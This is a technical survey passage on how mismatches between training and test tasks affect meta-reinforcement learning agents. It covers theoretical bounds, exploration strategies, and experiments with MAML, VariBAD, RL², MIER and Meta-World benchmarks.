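Total-variation distance is a crude guide to how much a mismatch hurts performance because it ignores how similar tasks are. If a simulated cheetah trains on target speeds between 0 and 2, a test on speeds between 2.0 and 2.1 has a distance of 1, the maximum, and so does a test of running backwards. An agent therefore won't necessarily fail when the bound is vacuous.

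### Too few training tasks

A mismatch can arise even if the designer has the right distribution, because meta-training may use only a finite list of tasks from it. Suppose the designer draws 40 speeds between 0 and 2 and trains the cheetah only on those. An agent that is Bayes-optimal for this list assigns zero prior probability to every other speed in that range.

Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, ask how many training tasks an agent needs. Their agent has T steps on each task and uses the policy that scores best on N sampled tasks. A policy with memory can respond differently to every possible history. The number of histories grows exponentially with T, and so does the number of training tasks that their basic guarantee requires.

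They then show that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. Their example has 2^T tasks, each with its own binary number of T digits. At each step the agent sees a state that probably matches the next digit, but its actions don't matter until the last step, when the right one depends on the number. Even 2^T training tasks can be too few. With T = 10 there are 1,024 tasks, and if all are equally likely, 1,024 random draws will miss about 37% of them. An agent tested on a missing number may see every digit correctly, but its prior excludes that number. It therefore treats some digits as noise and settles on a similar number from its training, for which the right action may be different.

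The example depends on similar tasks having unrelated solutions and on the agent having only one attempt. Tamar and colleagues point out that the cost at the end of the first episode reveals the right action, so an agent with k episodes can succeed in all but the first.

They also analyse penalising policies that put too much probability on a single action, which makes the learned policy depend less on any one training task. If the set of possible tasks is finite, the guarantee no longer contains a term that grows exponentially with T, but it requires more training tasks the rarer the rarest task is. In the binary example, every task has probability 1/2^T, so the number of training tasks required still grows exponentially with T.

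Rimon and colleagues get a better upper limit on regret when a few numbers are enough to describe a task. They estimate the task distribution by placing a small bell curve around each training task and averaging the curves, which gives some probability to tasks that lie between the training tasks. They then train the agent on tasks from this smoothed distribution. If d numbers describe a task and the true distribution is reasonably smooth, the limit shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(d+2)) with n training tasks, and grows only linearly with the horizon. Halving the limit takes about 8 times as many training tasks when d = 1, and about 4,000 times as many when d = 10.

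Without structure, d is large even for tiny problems. A task with five states, two actions and two cost levels needs 70 numbers if every transition and cost can vary freely. In Rimon and colleagues' main example, the agent looks for a goal somewhere on a half-circle, so a single angle identifies the task. They also cover tasks that lie only close to a low-dimensional space. The low dimension then determines the rate for estimating the distribution, but the approximation adds an error that can grow with the square of the horizon.

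Rimon and colleagues added smoothed tasks to the training of VariBAD on the half-circle and tested it on 50 unseen goals. With 10 training goals, VariBAD failed with or without the smoothed tasks. With 20 or 30, the smoothed tasks helped modestly. With 40, the original VariBAD was already close to optimal, even though the total variation distance between 40 points and a continuous half-circle is 1. Tasks made by blending the internal representations of existing ones worked less well than the smoothed tasks. Rimon and colleagues suggest that this may be because no real goals lie inside the half-circle.

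### Separating mismatch from other errors

Liu separates the effect of a shift from errors that arise without one. The revised analysis of 2026 bounds the gap between an agent's average return on its n training tasks and its expected return on test tasks. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{D(p_{\text{train}}\,\|\,p_{\text{test}})}+\sqrt{\frac{I(\theta;M_{1:n})}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)}\right)$$

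D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over training tasks of log(p_train/p_test). It is zero when the distributions are the same, and collecting more training tasks doesn't reduce it. The bound with separate terms for starting states, transitions and rewards limits how large D can be.

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity contains about another. I(θ; M₁:ₙ) is the information the meta-parameters θ contain about the particular training tasks M₁ to Mₙ, and its effect fades as n grows. I(φᵢ; Mᵢ | θ) is the information that φᵢ, the agent's adapted policy for task i, contains about that task beyond what θ already contains. This second term remains even with infinitely many training tasks, because an agent can't adapt to a task without picking up information about it.

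The mismatch term is large even for ordinary shifts. If the cheetah trains on speeds between 0 and 2 and is tested between 0 and 3, D is log 1.5, or about 0.41, and the mismatch term alone is 90% of 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible return. If the test range is only a tenth wider than the training range, reaching 2.2, the term is still 44% of that maximum. The same D appears in Liu's bound for a noisy version of MAML, so this theory gives no reason to expect gradient-based agents to handle the mismatch better. The gap is a drop in return, so it partly reflects how hard the test tasks are for any agent.

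D has the further oddity of being infinite whenever training includes tasks that the test distribution leaves out. A cheetah that trains on speeds between 0 and 3 and faces only speeds between 0 and 2 gets no guarantee at all, although every test task is familiar. Liu therefore treats broad-to-narrow training separately. In this analysis, tasks come in n pairs, and a coin flip Uᵢ decides which task of pair i the agent trains on. The gap is then at most the average, over samples and target tasks, of

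$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{n_{\text{target}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{I(f_i;U_i\mid M_{1:n})}$$

Here n_target is the number of sampled tasks that match the target, and fᵢ is the difference between the agent's results on the two tasks of pair i, counting only tasks that match the target. The information term is small if fᵢ contains little information about which task the agent trained on. The term is at most one bit, so this bound stays finite.

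Liu concludes that adding training tasks barely related to the target may not help, and can worsen the bound because n grows while n_target doesn't. The formula supports this only indirectly. If neither task in a pair matches the target, fᵢ is zero and the pair adds nothing to the sum, so unrelated tasks can raise the bound only by making the agent's results on the relevant tasks less stable.

### The best way to search for an unknown goal

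The results so far are upper limits on the loss, and the actual loss may be much smaller. Gupta and colleagues calculate the expected loss itself for one simple kind of task. The agent gets a reward only if it ends an episode in the goal state, and it doesn't know in advance which state that is. The dynamics are deterministic and the same in every task, so the agent can reliably reach whichever state it picks.

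Until it first finds the goal, the agent also chooses where to go with the same probabilities in every episode, even if it has already tried a state and found nothing there. After that, it returns to the goal every time. MAML fits this description when rewards are this sparse, because its policy gradient is zero until it receives some reward. RL² doesn't, because it can remember failed attempts.

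Let p(s) be the training probability that the goal is s, and ρ(s) the probability that the agent ends an episode there. If the goal is s, the search takes 1/ρ(s) episodes on average. Over all the goals, the expected search is

$$\sum_s \frac{p(s)}{\rho(s)}$$

The agent's visits have to add up to 1, so it can visit one state more often only by visiting others less. A little extra probability on s shortens the expected search at a rate of p(s)/ρ(s)². At the optimum this rate must be the same for every state, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one state to another. So ρ(s)² is proportional to p(s), which gives

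$$\rho^*(s)=\frac{\sqrt{p(s)}}{\sum_{s'}\sqrt{p(s')}}, \qquad \text{expected search}=\Big(\sum_s\sqrt{p(s)}\Big)^2$$

Suppose there are four possible goals with probabilities of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Their square roots are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1.8. The best agent therefore visits the goals with probabilities of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and needs 1.8² = 3.24 episodes on average. If the test distribution swaps the probabilities of the most common and rarest goals, the same agent needs 7.29 episodes, while an agent trained on that distribution would still need only 3.24. The table gives the average number of episodes that this agent and two alternatives need.

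| How the agent explores | Training probabilities | Reversed probabilities | Always the least-visited goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the square root of p | 3.24 | 7.29 | 9 |
| In proportion to p | 4 | 18.06 | 25 |
| Uniformly | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Exploring in proportion to p is no faster than exploring uniformly on the training distribution, and it is far slower after the reversal. If the test goal had zero probability in training, an agent following either of the first two rules would never visit it, so its expected search would be infinitely long.

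Uniform exploration also has the smallest worst-case regret. No matter how the agent divides its visits among four states, at least one state gets no more than a quarter of them, and a goal there takes at least four episodes to find on average. Only uniform exploration keeps the average at four for every goal. An agent trained on equally likely goals learns to explore uniformly, so Gupta and colleagues recommend training this way when the test distribution is unknown.

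Memory would shorten all these searches. An agent that never repeated a failed state would try the four goals from most to least probable in training, and would need 1.6 episodes on average in training and 3.4 after the reversal. The mismatch still roughly doubles the search, but no goal within the support takes more than four episodes.

### The price of breadth

In the four-goal example, the agent trained on uniform probabilities takes 0.76 more episodes than the agent trained on the original distribution if the test distribution matches the original, and 3.29 fewer if the probabilities are reversed. The uniform agent is the better choice if the chance of a reversal is above about 19%.

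The slowdown from a mismatch grows with the number of goals. If there are only four, all equally likely, the agent without memory needs four episodes on average to find the right one. If it trains uniformly on 100 goals that include those four, it needs 100 episodes to find a given goal, which makes it 25 times slower on the original tasks. A compromise is to spend 80% of episodes on the original four goals and spread the rest over the other 96. The agent then finds an original goal in five episodes on average, nearly as fast as before, but still needs 480 to find any other.

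Preparing an agent for every possible task would make learning impractically slow. Gupta and colleagues extend their result to tasks that reward only one exact trajectory, and uniform exploration again minimises the worst-case regret. With four actions and ten steps there can be over a million trajectories, so the search would take over a million episodes on average. Most real tasks give some reward along the way, which can guide the search, and Gupta and colleagues say that their bound is generally loose for ordinary rewards. A designer who wants uniform training tasks also has to decide what to make uniform, because making every target speed equally likely, for instance, does not make every gait equally likely.

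Breadth also increases the amount of meta-training needed. In Simchowitz and colleagues' guarantees, the number of training tasks needed to estimate a prior grows with the square of the number of arms if the payoffs are independent, and with the fourth power if they may be correlated. For six arms, these factors are 36 and 1,296. The extra training can be worthwhile. In an experiment with two groups of three correlated arms, an agent that used 5,000 episodes of random pulls to estimate the correlations was competitive with one that had the true prior. An agent that learned only the average payoffs and assumed the arms were independent levelled off at a much lower reward.

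## Experiments with test tasks outside the training range

Experiments can distinguish a slightly higher target speed from running backwards, which total-variation distance can't. Researchers usually take a family of tasks that differ in one quantity, such as target speed, direction or the response of a joint. They train an agent on part of the range and test it on the rest. They also test it on new tasks from the training part of the range, since an agent that does badly there too may have a problem unrelated to the shift.

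### Agents that learn from recorded data

Several recent experiments of this kind study offline meta-reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from recorded episodes and doesn't act during meta-training. The agent's two main parts are usually an encoder, which turns a batch of recorded steps into a short list of numbers called the task summary, and a policy, which chooses actions from the current state and that summary. These agents are memory-based because only the summary changes at test time, while the weights stay fixed.

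The experiments in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* cover nine families of simulated robot tasks. Each family had 20 training tasks, 10 test tasks from the same range and 10 from outside it. A separate agent learned each training task from scratch, and recordings cover its progress from random behaviour to near-expert performance. The encoder then learned to produce summaries that help a model predict several steps ahead. The meta-learned agent began each test task with an empty summary and updated it after every step. The table gives this method's average returns for eight of the families.

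| Robot and varying quantity | Position of the held-out tasks | Return within the training range | Return on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | Between training values | 706 | 756 |
| Finger, speed | Between training values | 943 | 948 |
| Walker, speed | Between training values | 786 | 773 |
| Cheetah, speed and body length | Beyond training values | 935 | 866 |
| Finger, speed and link length | Beyond training values | 972 | 887 |
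| Walker, speed and body length | Beyond training values | 937 | 788 |
| Hopper, mass | Beyond training values | 566 | 583 |
| Walker, friction | Beyond training values | 578 | 474 |

The agent's return barely fell on tasks between the training values. It fell by 7% to 18% on tasks outside their range in every task family but one of the five, the one that varied the hopper's mass.

The contrast may partly reflect how the tests were designed. The cheetah trained on speeds from −10 to −6, −2 to 2 and 6 to 10, and was tested on speeds in the two gaps. All six methods scored higher in the gaps than on the training speeds, likely because the gaps exclude the fastest speeds, which are probably the hardest. An easier test could hide a real loss from the shift, and comparison with an agent trained on the gap speeds would have helped reveal it. The length-and-speed tests also change two quantities,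 which may explain part of their larger drop.

In the walker's friction test, the temporal-consistency method lost its advantage outside the training range. Within the range, it had the highest average, at 578 against 522 for the next best method. On held-out friction values, it was in the middle of the six methods, which all scored between 435 and 485.

The ninth family, in which an ant-like robot must walk in a given direction, had the largest drop, from 756 to 411. However, this isn't a test of extrapolation if the printed ranges are correct. The training angles run from −π to π, the whole circle, and the held-out angles run from π to 1.5π and from −1.5π to −π. Angles repeat every 2π, so the ant had already trained on these directions. Either a printed range is wrong or the ant was worse at walking in those directions for some other reason.

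Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*, held out ranges that are easier to interpret. Their agent, MetaSTAR, summarises the task with a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. It also trains on episodes that the world model generates, with a penalty on the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't support.

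The cheetah trained on target speeds from 0.5 to 2.5 and was tested on speeds from 0 to 0.5 and from 2.5 to 3. The ant trained on every direction except a 90° wedge. Two further tests used sparse rewards. In one, a point-shaped robot looks for a goal on a half-circle and gets a reward only within 0.2 of the goal. In the other, the cheetah gets a reward only within 0.5 of its target speed. The table compares MetaSTAR's returns in the final test episode with the best return among four older methods.

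| Test | MetaSTAR, training range | MetaSTAR, held-out range | Best older method, training range | Best older method, held-out range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 269 | 59 | 200 | about 0 |
| Cheetah, speed | −53 | −107 | −68 | −110 |
| Point robot, sparse reward | 36 | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| Cheetah, sparse reward | 269 | 142 | 240 | 135 |

MetaSTAR did much better than the older methods on the held-out ant directions. Its lead on the held-out cheetah speeds was small, and on the sparse-reward point robot it went from clearly ahead to slightly behind. Each method had only three training runs, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

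If the held-out targets cover their ranges evenly, a cheetah that always ran at the training speed closest to its target would be off by 0.25 on average, which would lower its return by 50 over a 200-step episode. MetaSTAR's return dropped by 54, so its cheetah may have adapted about as well as an agent that cannot leave its training range but picks the end nearer the target.

The same reasoning doesn't explain the ant's result. An ant that walked in the closest training direction would be at most 45° off and would keep, on average, about 90% of its progress in the target direction. MetaSTAR kept only 22% of its return, so an inability to walk in unfamiliar directions can't explain the loss. The agent probably walked in a badly wrong direction. It did poorly even though the held-out wedge has training directions on both sides, so in that sense it only had to interpolate.

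### Consistency

An agent that keeps changing its weights at test time might overcome such failures by learning the new task from its own experience. This is the appeal of consistency. In the definition that Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, take from Finn's thesis of 2018, a learning procedure f is consistent if

$$\lim_{|D|\to\infty} f(D, x^*) = y^*$$

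for every input x* and correct output y* of the task. D is the data from the task, and |D| is the amount of it. In reinforcement learning, f is usually a policy or an estimate of future reward.

The idea grew out of Finn and Levine's work on gradient-based meta-learning. They proved that a deep enough network can approximate any learning procedure with a single gradient step, as long as the procedure doesn't depend on the order of its examples. So MAML can in principle represent as wide a range of learning procedures as a network that takes the whole dataset as input. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient steps from the weights MAML learns will lead to the best solution.

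A model meta-trained with MAML to learn sine curves in five gradient steps continued to improve when given more steps, especially on curves outside the training distribution. On handwritten characters, 100 gradient steps on the same 20 examples did not lower the test accuracy of a MAML-trained network, while a randomly initialised network overfitted badly.

In these experiments, the learner received the correct answer for each example, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to find rewarding behaviour itself. Its gradient is only as informative as the episodes it collects. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning typically has no theoretical guarantee of consistency, and that calling MAML consistent is a convention. They therefore tested whether the label predicts anything in practice.

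### Continued training on unfamiliar tasks

Xiong and colleagues compared MAML with two memory-based agents, RL² and VariBAD. They tested each memory-based agent both in its normal form, with fixed weights, and in a form that continues to update all its weights on the test task. They used five sets of tasks:

- **Navigation.** A point starts at the centre of a circle and has to reach an unknown goal on the edge. The reward is the negative distance to the goal. Agents trained on one quarter of the circle and were tested on the others.
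- **Sparse navigation.** The layout is the same, but the reward is zero unless the point is close to the goal.
- **Cheetah speed.** The target speeds fall into six bands, each one unit wide, from −3 to 3. Agents trained on one band and were tested on the others.
- **Cheetah speed to direction.** After training on a band of speeds, the cheetah has to run as far as possible forwards or backwards.
- **Cheetah and ant.** An agent trained to run in a given direction with one body has to do so with the other.

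They scored each agent by comparing its return after adaptation with that of an agent trained from scratch on the test task:

$$\text{consistency score} = \frac{R_{\text{adapted}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

A score of 1 means the meta-trained agent performed as well as the one trained from scratch, and 0 means it performed no better than a network with random weights. The table gives the average over all pairs of different training and test ranges.

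| Agent | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah speed | Speed to direction | Cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², updated weights | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, updated weights | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

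With fixed weights, the memory-based agents performed on average about as well as an untrained network on cheetah speeds outside the training range, and worse than one in navigation. The negative navigation scores make sense because a random policy stays fairly close to the centre, about one unit from any goal, whereas an agent that heads for the wrong side can end up two units away.

Updating the weights raised all of these scores. VariBAD then matched MAML's 0.99 on cheetah speed, so the difference between "consistent" and "inconsistent" agents came largely from whether their weights could change at test time. Agents that updated their weights also had much more practice. They had two million steps on each cheetah-speed task, or 10,000 episodes of 200 steps, while a fixed-weight agent adapts within a few episodes. RL²'s improvement from 0.00 to 0.78 therefore came from the combination of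 new weights and this additional practice.

The cheetah experiment also includes the comparison needed to test the 2018 claim, because agents from all six training bands faced the same test tasks. Agents generally adapted better and faster the closer their training band was to the test band. The difficulty of the test tasks can't explain this difference, so it is direct evidence that the match between training and test tasks matters.

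An agent trained from scratch has a consistency score of 1 by definition, so a high score does not show that meta-training helped. Xiong and colleagues therefore also measured speed, using a consistency rate. This is the number of steps that training from scratch takes to approach its best return, divided by the number that the meta-trained agent takes to approach its own. If both reach a similar return, a rate above 1 means that meta-training sped up learning, and a rate below 1 means that it slowed learning down, which is negative transfer.

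In the cheetah experiment, meta-training generally saved time only if the midpoint of the test speeds was closer to the midpoint of the training speeds than to zero. An agent trained on speeds from 1 to 2 should therefore learn speeds from 2 to 3 faster than a new agent would, because 2.5 is closer to 1.5 than to 0. An agent trained on speeds from 2 to 3 should learn speeds from 0 to 1 more slowly than a new agent, as should any agent that has to switch from running forwards to running backwards. In ordinary navigation, RL² and VariBAD with updated weights learned more slowly than new agents on most unfamiliar tasks, though they could still solve many of them.

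MAML scored 0.00 on sparse navigation because the agent explored only in the direction of its training goals, so it never received a reward on the other side of the circle. Every gradient was exactly zero throughout adaptation, and the agent's weights never changed. The consistency rate is misleading here because MAML reaches its best return almost immediately and so appears to learn extremely fast, even though that return is useless.

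RL² and VariBAD did somewhat better once they could update their weights. With fixed weights, a VariBAD agent trained on goals to the left kept following the same path to the left. Once updates began, it wandered and sometimes found a goal on the right, though this accidental exploration often failed. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the agent wandered because VariBAD also trains a network that models the environment and another that estimates future reward. Both networks keep changing even when all rewards are zero, which disturbs the policy.

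In a second set of experiments, agents continued meta-training on many tasks from the new range and then faced unseen tasks from that range. Relative to agents meta-trained on that range from the start, VariBAD scored 1.05 on cheetah speed and 0.79 on sparse navigation, and RL² scored 0.98 and 0.71. MAML still scored about zero on sparse navigation. The memory-based agents recovered because they had trained on tasks from the new range, which means the test tasks no longer came from outside the training distribution.

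### Adapting a model before the policy

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) introduces MIER, a method designed to get the benefits of gradient learning from a few hundred steps rather than two million per task. MIER relies on the observation that learning to predict an environment is easier than learning to act in it, because every step shows the correct prediction, regardless of which policy produced the step.

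MIER has a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state, the action and a task summary. On a new task, it works as follows:

1. The agent collects one or two episodes with its existing policy.
2. It adjusts the task summary by gradient descent until the model predicts those episodes well. If necessary, it also adjusts the model's weights.
3. It goes back to the states stored from all its training tasks, chooses a new action in each, and uses the adapted model to predict what would happen in the *new* task. Mendonca and colleagues call this experience relabelling.
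4. It trains the policy on this synthetic experience with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The model predicts only one step at a time from a real stored state, so its errors don't build up over a long simulated episode. If the tasks differ only in their rewards, relabelling is simpler because the agent keeps each stored state, action and next state and replaces only the reward.

The first two steps are enough for meta-training tasks, because the policy has learned to use the kind of summaries it receives on them. The last two steps are for unfamiliar tasks, where the model may fit the data well but produce a summary of a kind the policy did not encounter in training.

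Mendonca and colleagues tested MIER on cheetah speeds from 2.5 to 3, after training it on speeds from either 0 to 2.5 or 0 to 1.5. The agent received only 200 steps of experience, or one episode. After training on the wider range, MIER did about as well as MQL, an earlier method that gives more weight to old experience resembling the new task. After training on the narrower range, it did better than every other method in the comparison. Relabelling helped in both cases.

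They also trained an ant on directions covering three quarters of a circle and tested it on the remaining quarter. MIER beat the earlier methods by a large margin, though every method did worse the further a direction was from the training range.

The third kind of test changed the dynamics by reversing some joints, so that a command to bend a joint would straighten it. The cheetah has six joints. In each training task, three of the first five were reversed and the sixth was always normal. In each test task, the sixth was reversed along with two others. MIER did substantially better than PEARL, MAML and a method that only adapts a model and plans with it. In a similar test with an ant's eight joints, MIER did better than PEARL only when it used relabelling.

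These results are encouraging because the agent had at most 400 steps on each new task. However, the comparison puts MAML at a disadvantage, because all the methods had the same amount of meta-training, usually 1.5 million steps, and MAML typically needs far more than the others. Xiong and colleagues gave it 10 million steps on their cheetah-speed tasks, and it adapted well. MIER's advantage over MAML may therefore come partly from more efficient meta-training.

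Relabelling also depends on which states the agent has stored. An agent trained on speeds up to 1.5 may have few recordings of a cheetah running at 3. Assigning new rewards can make those recordings more useful, but it adds no data about speeds the agent never reached.

### Where adaptation breaks down

An agent can fail on an unfamiliar task because it misidentifies the task, acts badly on an unfamiliar task summary, or explores too narrowly to identify the task. These failures can produce equally low scores but need different remedies.

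MetaSTAR's ant probably misidentified its task, since even the nearest familiar direction would have earned much more reward. The temporal-consistency experiments also suggest that identification is a weakness. The difference in predictions between a model that knew the true task and one that had only the summary was usually larger than the other two sources of error measured. But the researchers measured all three on the recorded steps used to train the networks, so this result doesn't establish what goes wrong outside the training range.

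Identifying the test task better may not be enough. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, point out that during meta-training the policy receives only summaries of training tasks. If the encoder works properly, a task outside the training range produces a summary outside that range, which the policy has not practised with. Mendonca and colleagues' reversed-joint tests support this argument. MIER identified the task in the same way with and without relabelling. Relabelling differed mainly in retraining the policy, which improved the results.

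Jeong and colleagues' method, PLATO, trains the policy in advance on invented tasks meant to lie outside the training range. It creates them by pushing the summaries of training tasks away from their average. A summary at twice the typical distance from the average moves four times as far as a typical one. Several learned models then generate short episodes for each invented task, and the policy learns less from any step on which the models' predictions differ. On eight families of simulated robot tasks, PLATO had a higher average return outside the training range than five earlier methods.

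PLATO assumes that unfamiliar tasks lie further from the average than familiar ones. This holds for a cheetah that has to run faster than it did in training, but not for one whose target speed falls in a gap between training speeds. The policy also relies on value estimates that come only from real training tasks, so those estimates have to extrapolate too. Jeong and colleagues designed PLATO only for extrapolation within one family of tasks.

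MAML on sparse navigation is the clearest example of narrow exploration, and it matches what Ajay and colleagues found with hidden targets just outside the training region. Qian and colleagues show that poor exploration can hurt performance even *within* the training range. They tested each agent on the sparse-reward point robot, both with recorded experience of the test task and with experience the agent had to collect itself. The older method UNICORN scored 40 with the recordings and 6 without them, while MetaSTAR scored 42 and 21. UNICORN's policy could evidently solve the task when given a summary of good data, but the agent could not gather such data itself.

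An agent that gathers no useful data gains little from a better encoder, a better-prepared policy or a consistent learning rule. MIER would face this problem too if its existing policy never reached the goal. The first episodes would contain only zero rewards, and the model could learn to predict zero everywhere. We can't tell from Mendonca and colleagues' tests how serious this would be, because a running robot gets informative rewards almost from the first step.

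### Does gradient learning remove the limit?

Xiong and colleagues' results support a natural objection to the 2018 claim. If an agent can always fall back on ordinary gradient learning, its training distribution shouldn't limit what it can eventually do. On most of their tasks with informative rewards, this was roughly true of MAML and of VariBAD with updated weights, but far from true of the two agents with fixed weights.

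Gradient learning on the test task removes much of the limit on final performance when rewards are informative, but this is a much weaker objection to the claim that distribution shift limits how quickly agents learn. An agent that needs thousands of episodes has lost most of the advantage of meta-learning, and if behaviors it learned in meta-training interfere with the new task, starting from scratch would have been better. The benefit of meta-training still shrinks as the test tasks differ more from the training tasks.

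A real robot running continuously at 20 steps per second would take about 28 hours to complete two million steps on one new task, and almost six days to complete the ten million that Xiong and colleagues allowed for switching between the cheetah and the ant. At that rate, MIER needs only 10 to 20 seconds of new experience, but it has to keep the data recorded during meta-training and retrain its policy for each unfamiliar task.

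Jeong and colleagues mention robotics, healthcare and autonomous driving as areas where trial and error is expensive or unsafe, which is one reason to train on recorded data. VariBAD's wandering was harmless on an empty circle but would be unacceptable in a car.

Someone also has to notice that the task is unfamiliar before switching on the weight updates. Xiong and colleagues considered leaving the updates on permanently, but this temporarily lowered VariBAD's performance on some familiar tasks. They leave automatic detection to future work. One possible signal is whether any training task explains the agent's experience well. This check could have helped the bandit agent that settled on the worse arm detect that its task was unfamiliar, despite its growing confidence.

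### The limits of changing one parameter

Tests that vary one quantity can make an agent look more adaptable than it is, because the closest behaviour it learned in training often earns a good part of the reward. In Qian and colleagues' sparse cheetah test, the agent earned a reward for running within 0.5 of the target speed, and no held-out target was more than 0.5 from the training range. A cheetah that never left its training speeds could earn rewards on every test task. About half of the point robot's held-out positions were also close enough to a training goal that going to that goal would earn a reward.

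The parameter is also an unreliable measure of how different two tasks are. Xiong and colleagues found that cheetahs trained to run at a set speed in one direction learned quite well to run as far as possible in the opposite direction, perhaps because knowing how to run fast helped in both tasks. Transfer from the ant to the cheetah worked much better than the reverse, even though an ordinary distance between two tasks is the same in both directions. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the field needs better measures of shift.

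The main limitation of these experiments is that the designer has already chosen what varies between tasks. An agent trained on many target speeds has learned that the reward depends on speed, so at test time it only has to find the target speed. Good performance at a target speed of 3 is therefore weak evidence that the agent can handle a different kind of task, such as opening a window after learning to push a puck, where it must also work out what kind of behavior is rewarded.

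## Benchmarks with test tasks of a different kind

Opening a drawer after training on doors is harder for an agent than running at a new target speed, because it requires a different movement. A drawer handle moves in a straight line, so pulling it along an arc, like a door handle, will jam the drawer. The agent has to discover that its old movement fails and find one that works.

In Meta-World, observations consist mostly of coordinates, so they don't show the agent which kind of object it faces. A door handle and a drawer handle are both represented as points in space. This is one reason Yu and colleagues vary the positions of objects within every kind of task. If doors always stood in one place and drawers in another, an agent could memorise which object was in each place and never learn to identify the object by pulling its handle.

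### Ten kinds of task as a sample

Yu and colleagues' ML1 test varies only positions within one kind of task, but their ML10 and ML45 meta-learning tests evaluate the agent on kinds of task it did not train on. ML10 has ten kinds for training and five others for testing, and ML45 has 45 for training and five others for testing. The agent gets no label that identifies the task. An attempt succeeds if the object ends up close to its goal, for example within 5 cm.

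It is easy to check whether training and test tasks share a distribution when the tasks are target speeds, because the designer has written the distribution down. Nobody can write it down for ML10, and its test tasks can be described as in or out of distribution without changing an agent's score. If the distribution is just the ten training kinds, with random positions within each, the five test kinds have zero probability and are strictly out of distribution. If all fifteen kinds are a sample from a wider population, such as everything a robot arm might do at a table, the test tasks are in-distribution, and the agent's problem is that it has only ten examples from that population.

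*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), a reworked version of the benchmark, describes the same tests using separate training and test distributions. This seems more accurate, though it doesn't make either distribution easier to specify. The sample of tasks isn't random either, because Yu and colleagues chose the kinds of training task to resemble the test kinds.

Unlimited variation in positions doesn't add new kinds of task to the training set. Rimon and colleagues' agent could manage with 40 training goals because a single angle described every task. It is unclear how many numbers would be needed to describe the differences between a drawer, a lever and a coffee machine, but if it takes more than two or three, ten examples won't cover much of the variation.

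### The 2019 results

Yu and colleagues tested MAML, RL² and PEARL. The table gives the average success rates they reported in 2019.

| Agent | ML10, training kinds | ML10, new kinds | ML45, training kinds | ML45, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 25% | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| RL² | 50% | 10% | 43% | 20% |
| PEARL | 43% | 0% | 11% | 30% |

RL² and PEARL show the expected drop on ML10. But on both benchmarks MAML did better on the new kinds of task than on its training kinds, and so did PEARL on ML45. The most likely reason is that the five test kinds were easier than the average training kind, in which case the difference between the columns doesn't measure how much the shift hurt performance. There are also only five test kinds, so each accounts for 20 percentage points. PEARL's 30% could mean that it solved one kind every time and another half the time.

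The training columns show that no agent succeeded more than half the time even on the kinds of task it had trained on, which makes it hard to learn much about generalisation from the test results. Ordinary reinforcement learning could solve each kind of task separately. Yu and colleagues also trained multi-task agents, which receive a label for the current task and never face a new one. The best of these succeeded 88% of the time with ten kinds of task but only 36% with 50, even though the objects and goals stayed in fixed positions. Their difficulty must therefore have come from learning many tasks at once.

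### How the reward scale changed the ranking

RL²'s poor result on new kinds of task was also partly due to Meta-World's reward functions. In the first version of the benchmark, the designers wrote a reward function for picking up and placing an object and adapted it for the other tasks. On the pick-and-place task, the reward per step started slightly below zero and reached about 1,200 on success. The developers later replaced these functions with ones that stay between 0 and 10, but they didn't document the change properly, and researchers went on comparing scores from the two versions.

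McLean and colleagues ran MAML and RL² with both sets of rewards. With the new rewards, they found no statistical difference between the two agents on the test tasks of ML10 and ML45. With the old ones, RL² fell well behind and matched its 2019 performance. They think this is because RL² receives the raw reward as an input, so rewards on a large and uneven scale make it hard to train. MAML uses rewards only to compute its gradient steps, and did about equally well with either version. These results suggest that much of the difference between the two agents in the 2019 table came from the scale of the rewards, rather than from gradient-based agents coping better with new kinds of task than memory-based ones.

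The difference in rewards also affected multi-task results. One publication listed success rates on the ten-task test of 88.7% for MOORE, 85.4% for PaCo and 71.8% for soft modularization, but the soft modularization figure came from the old rewards. When McLean and colleagues ran all three methods on the new rewards, MOORE scored 83.2%, PaCo 73.6% and soft modularization 84.9%, the highest of the three.

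*Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* (2020) had already suggested that reward scaling might explain inconsistent results on ML45. It also reports that its gradient-based method would do slightly worse there than plain multi-task training followed by fine-tuning, if trial runs on the new task could be used to decide when to stop fine-tuning. So even real progress on a new kind of task doesn't establish that meta-learning produced it.

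Fixing the rewards did not solve ML10 or ML45. McLean and colleagues describe overall performance as modest, and MAML did about equally well whatever the size of the training set. They see a gap between ML1, where current methods struggle less, and ML10 and ML45, which test agents on new kinds of task, and they suggest that future benchmarks should fill it.

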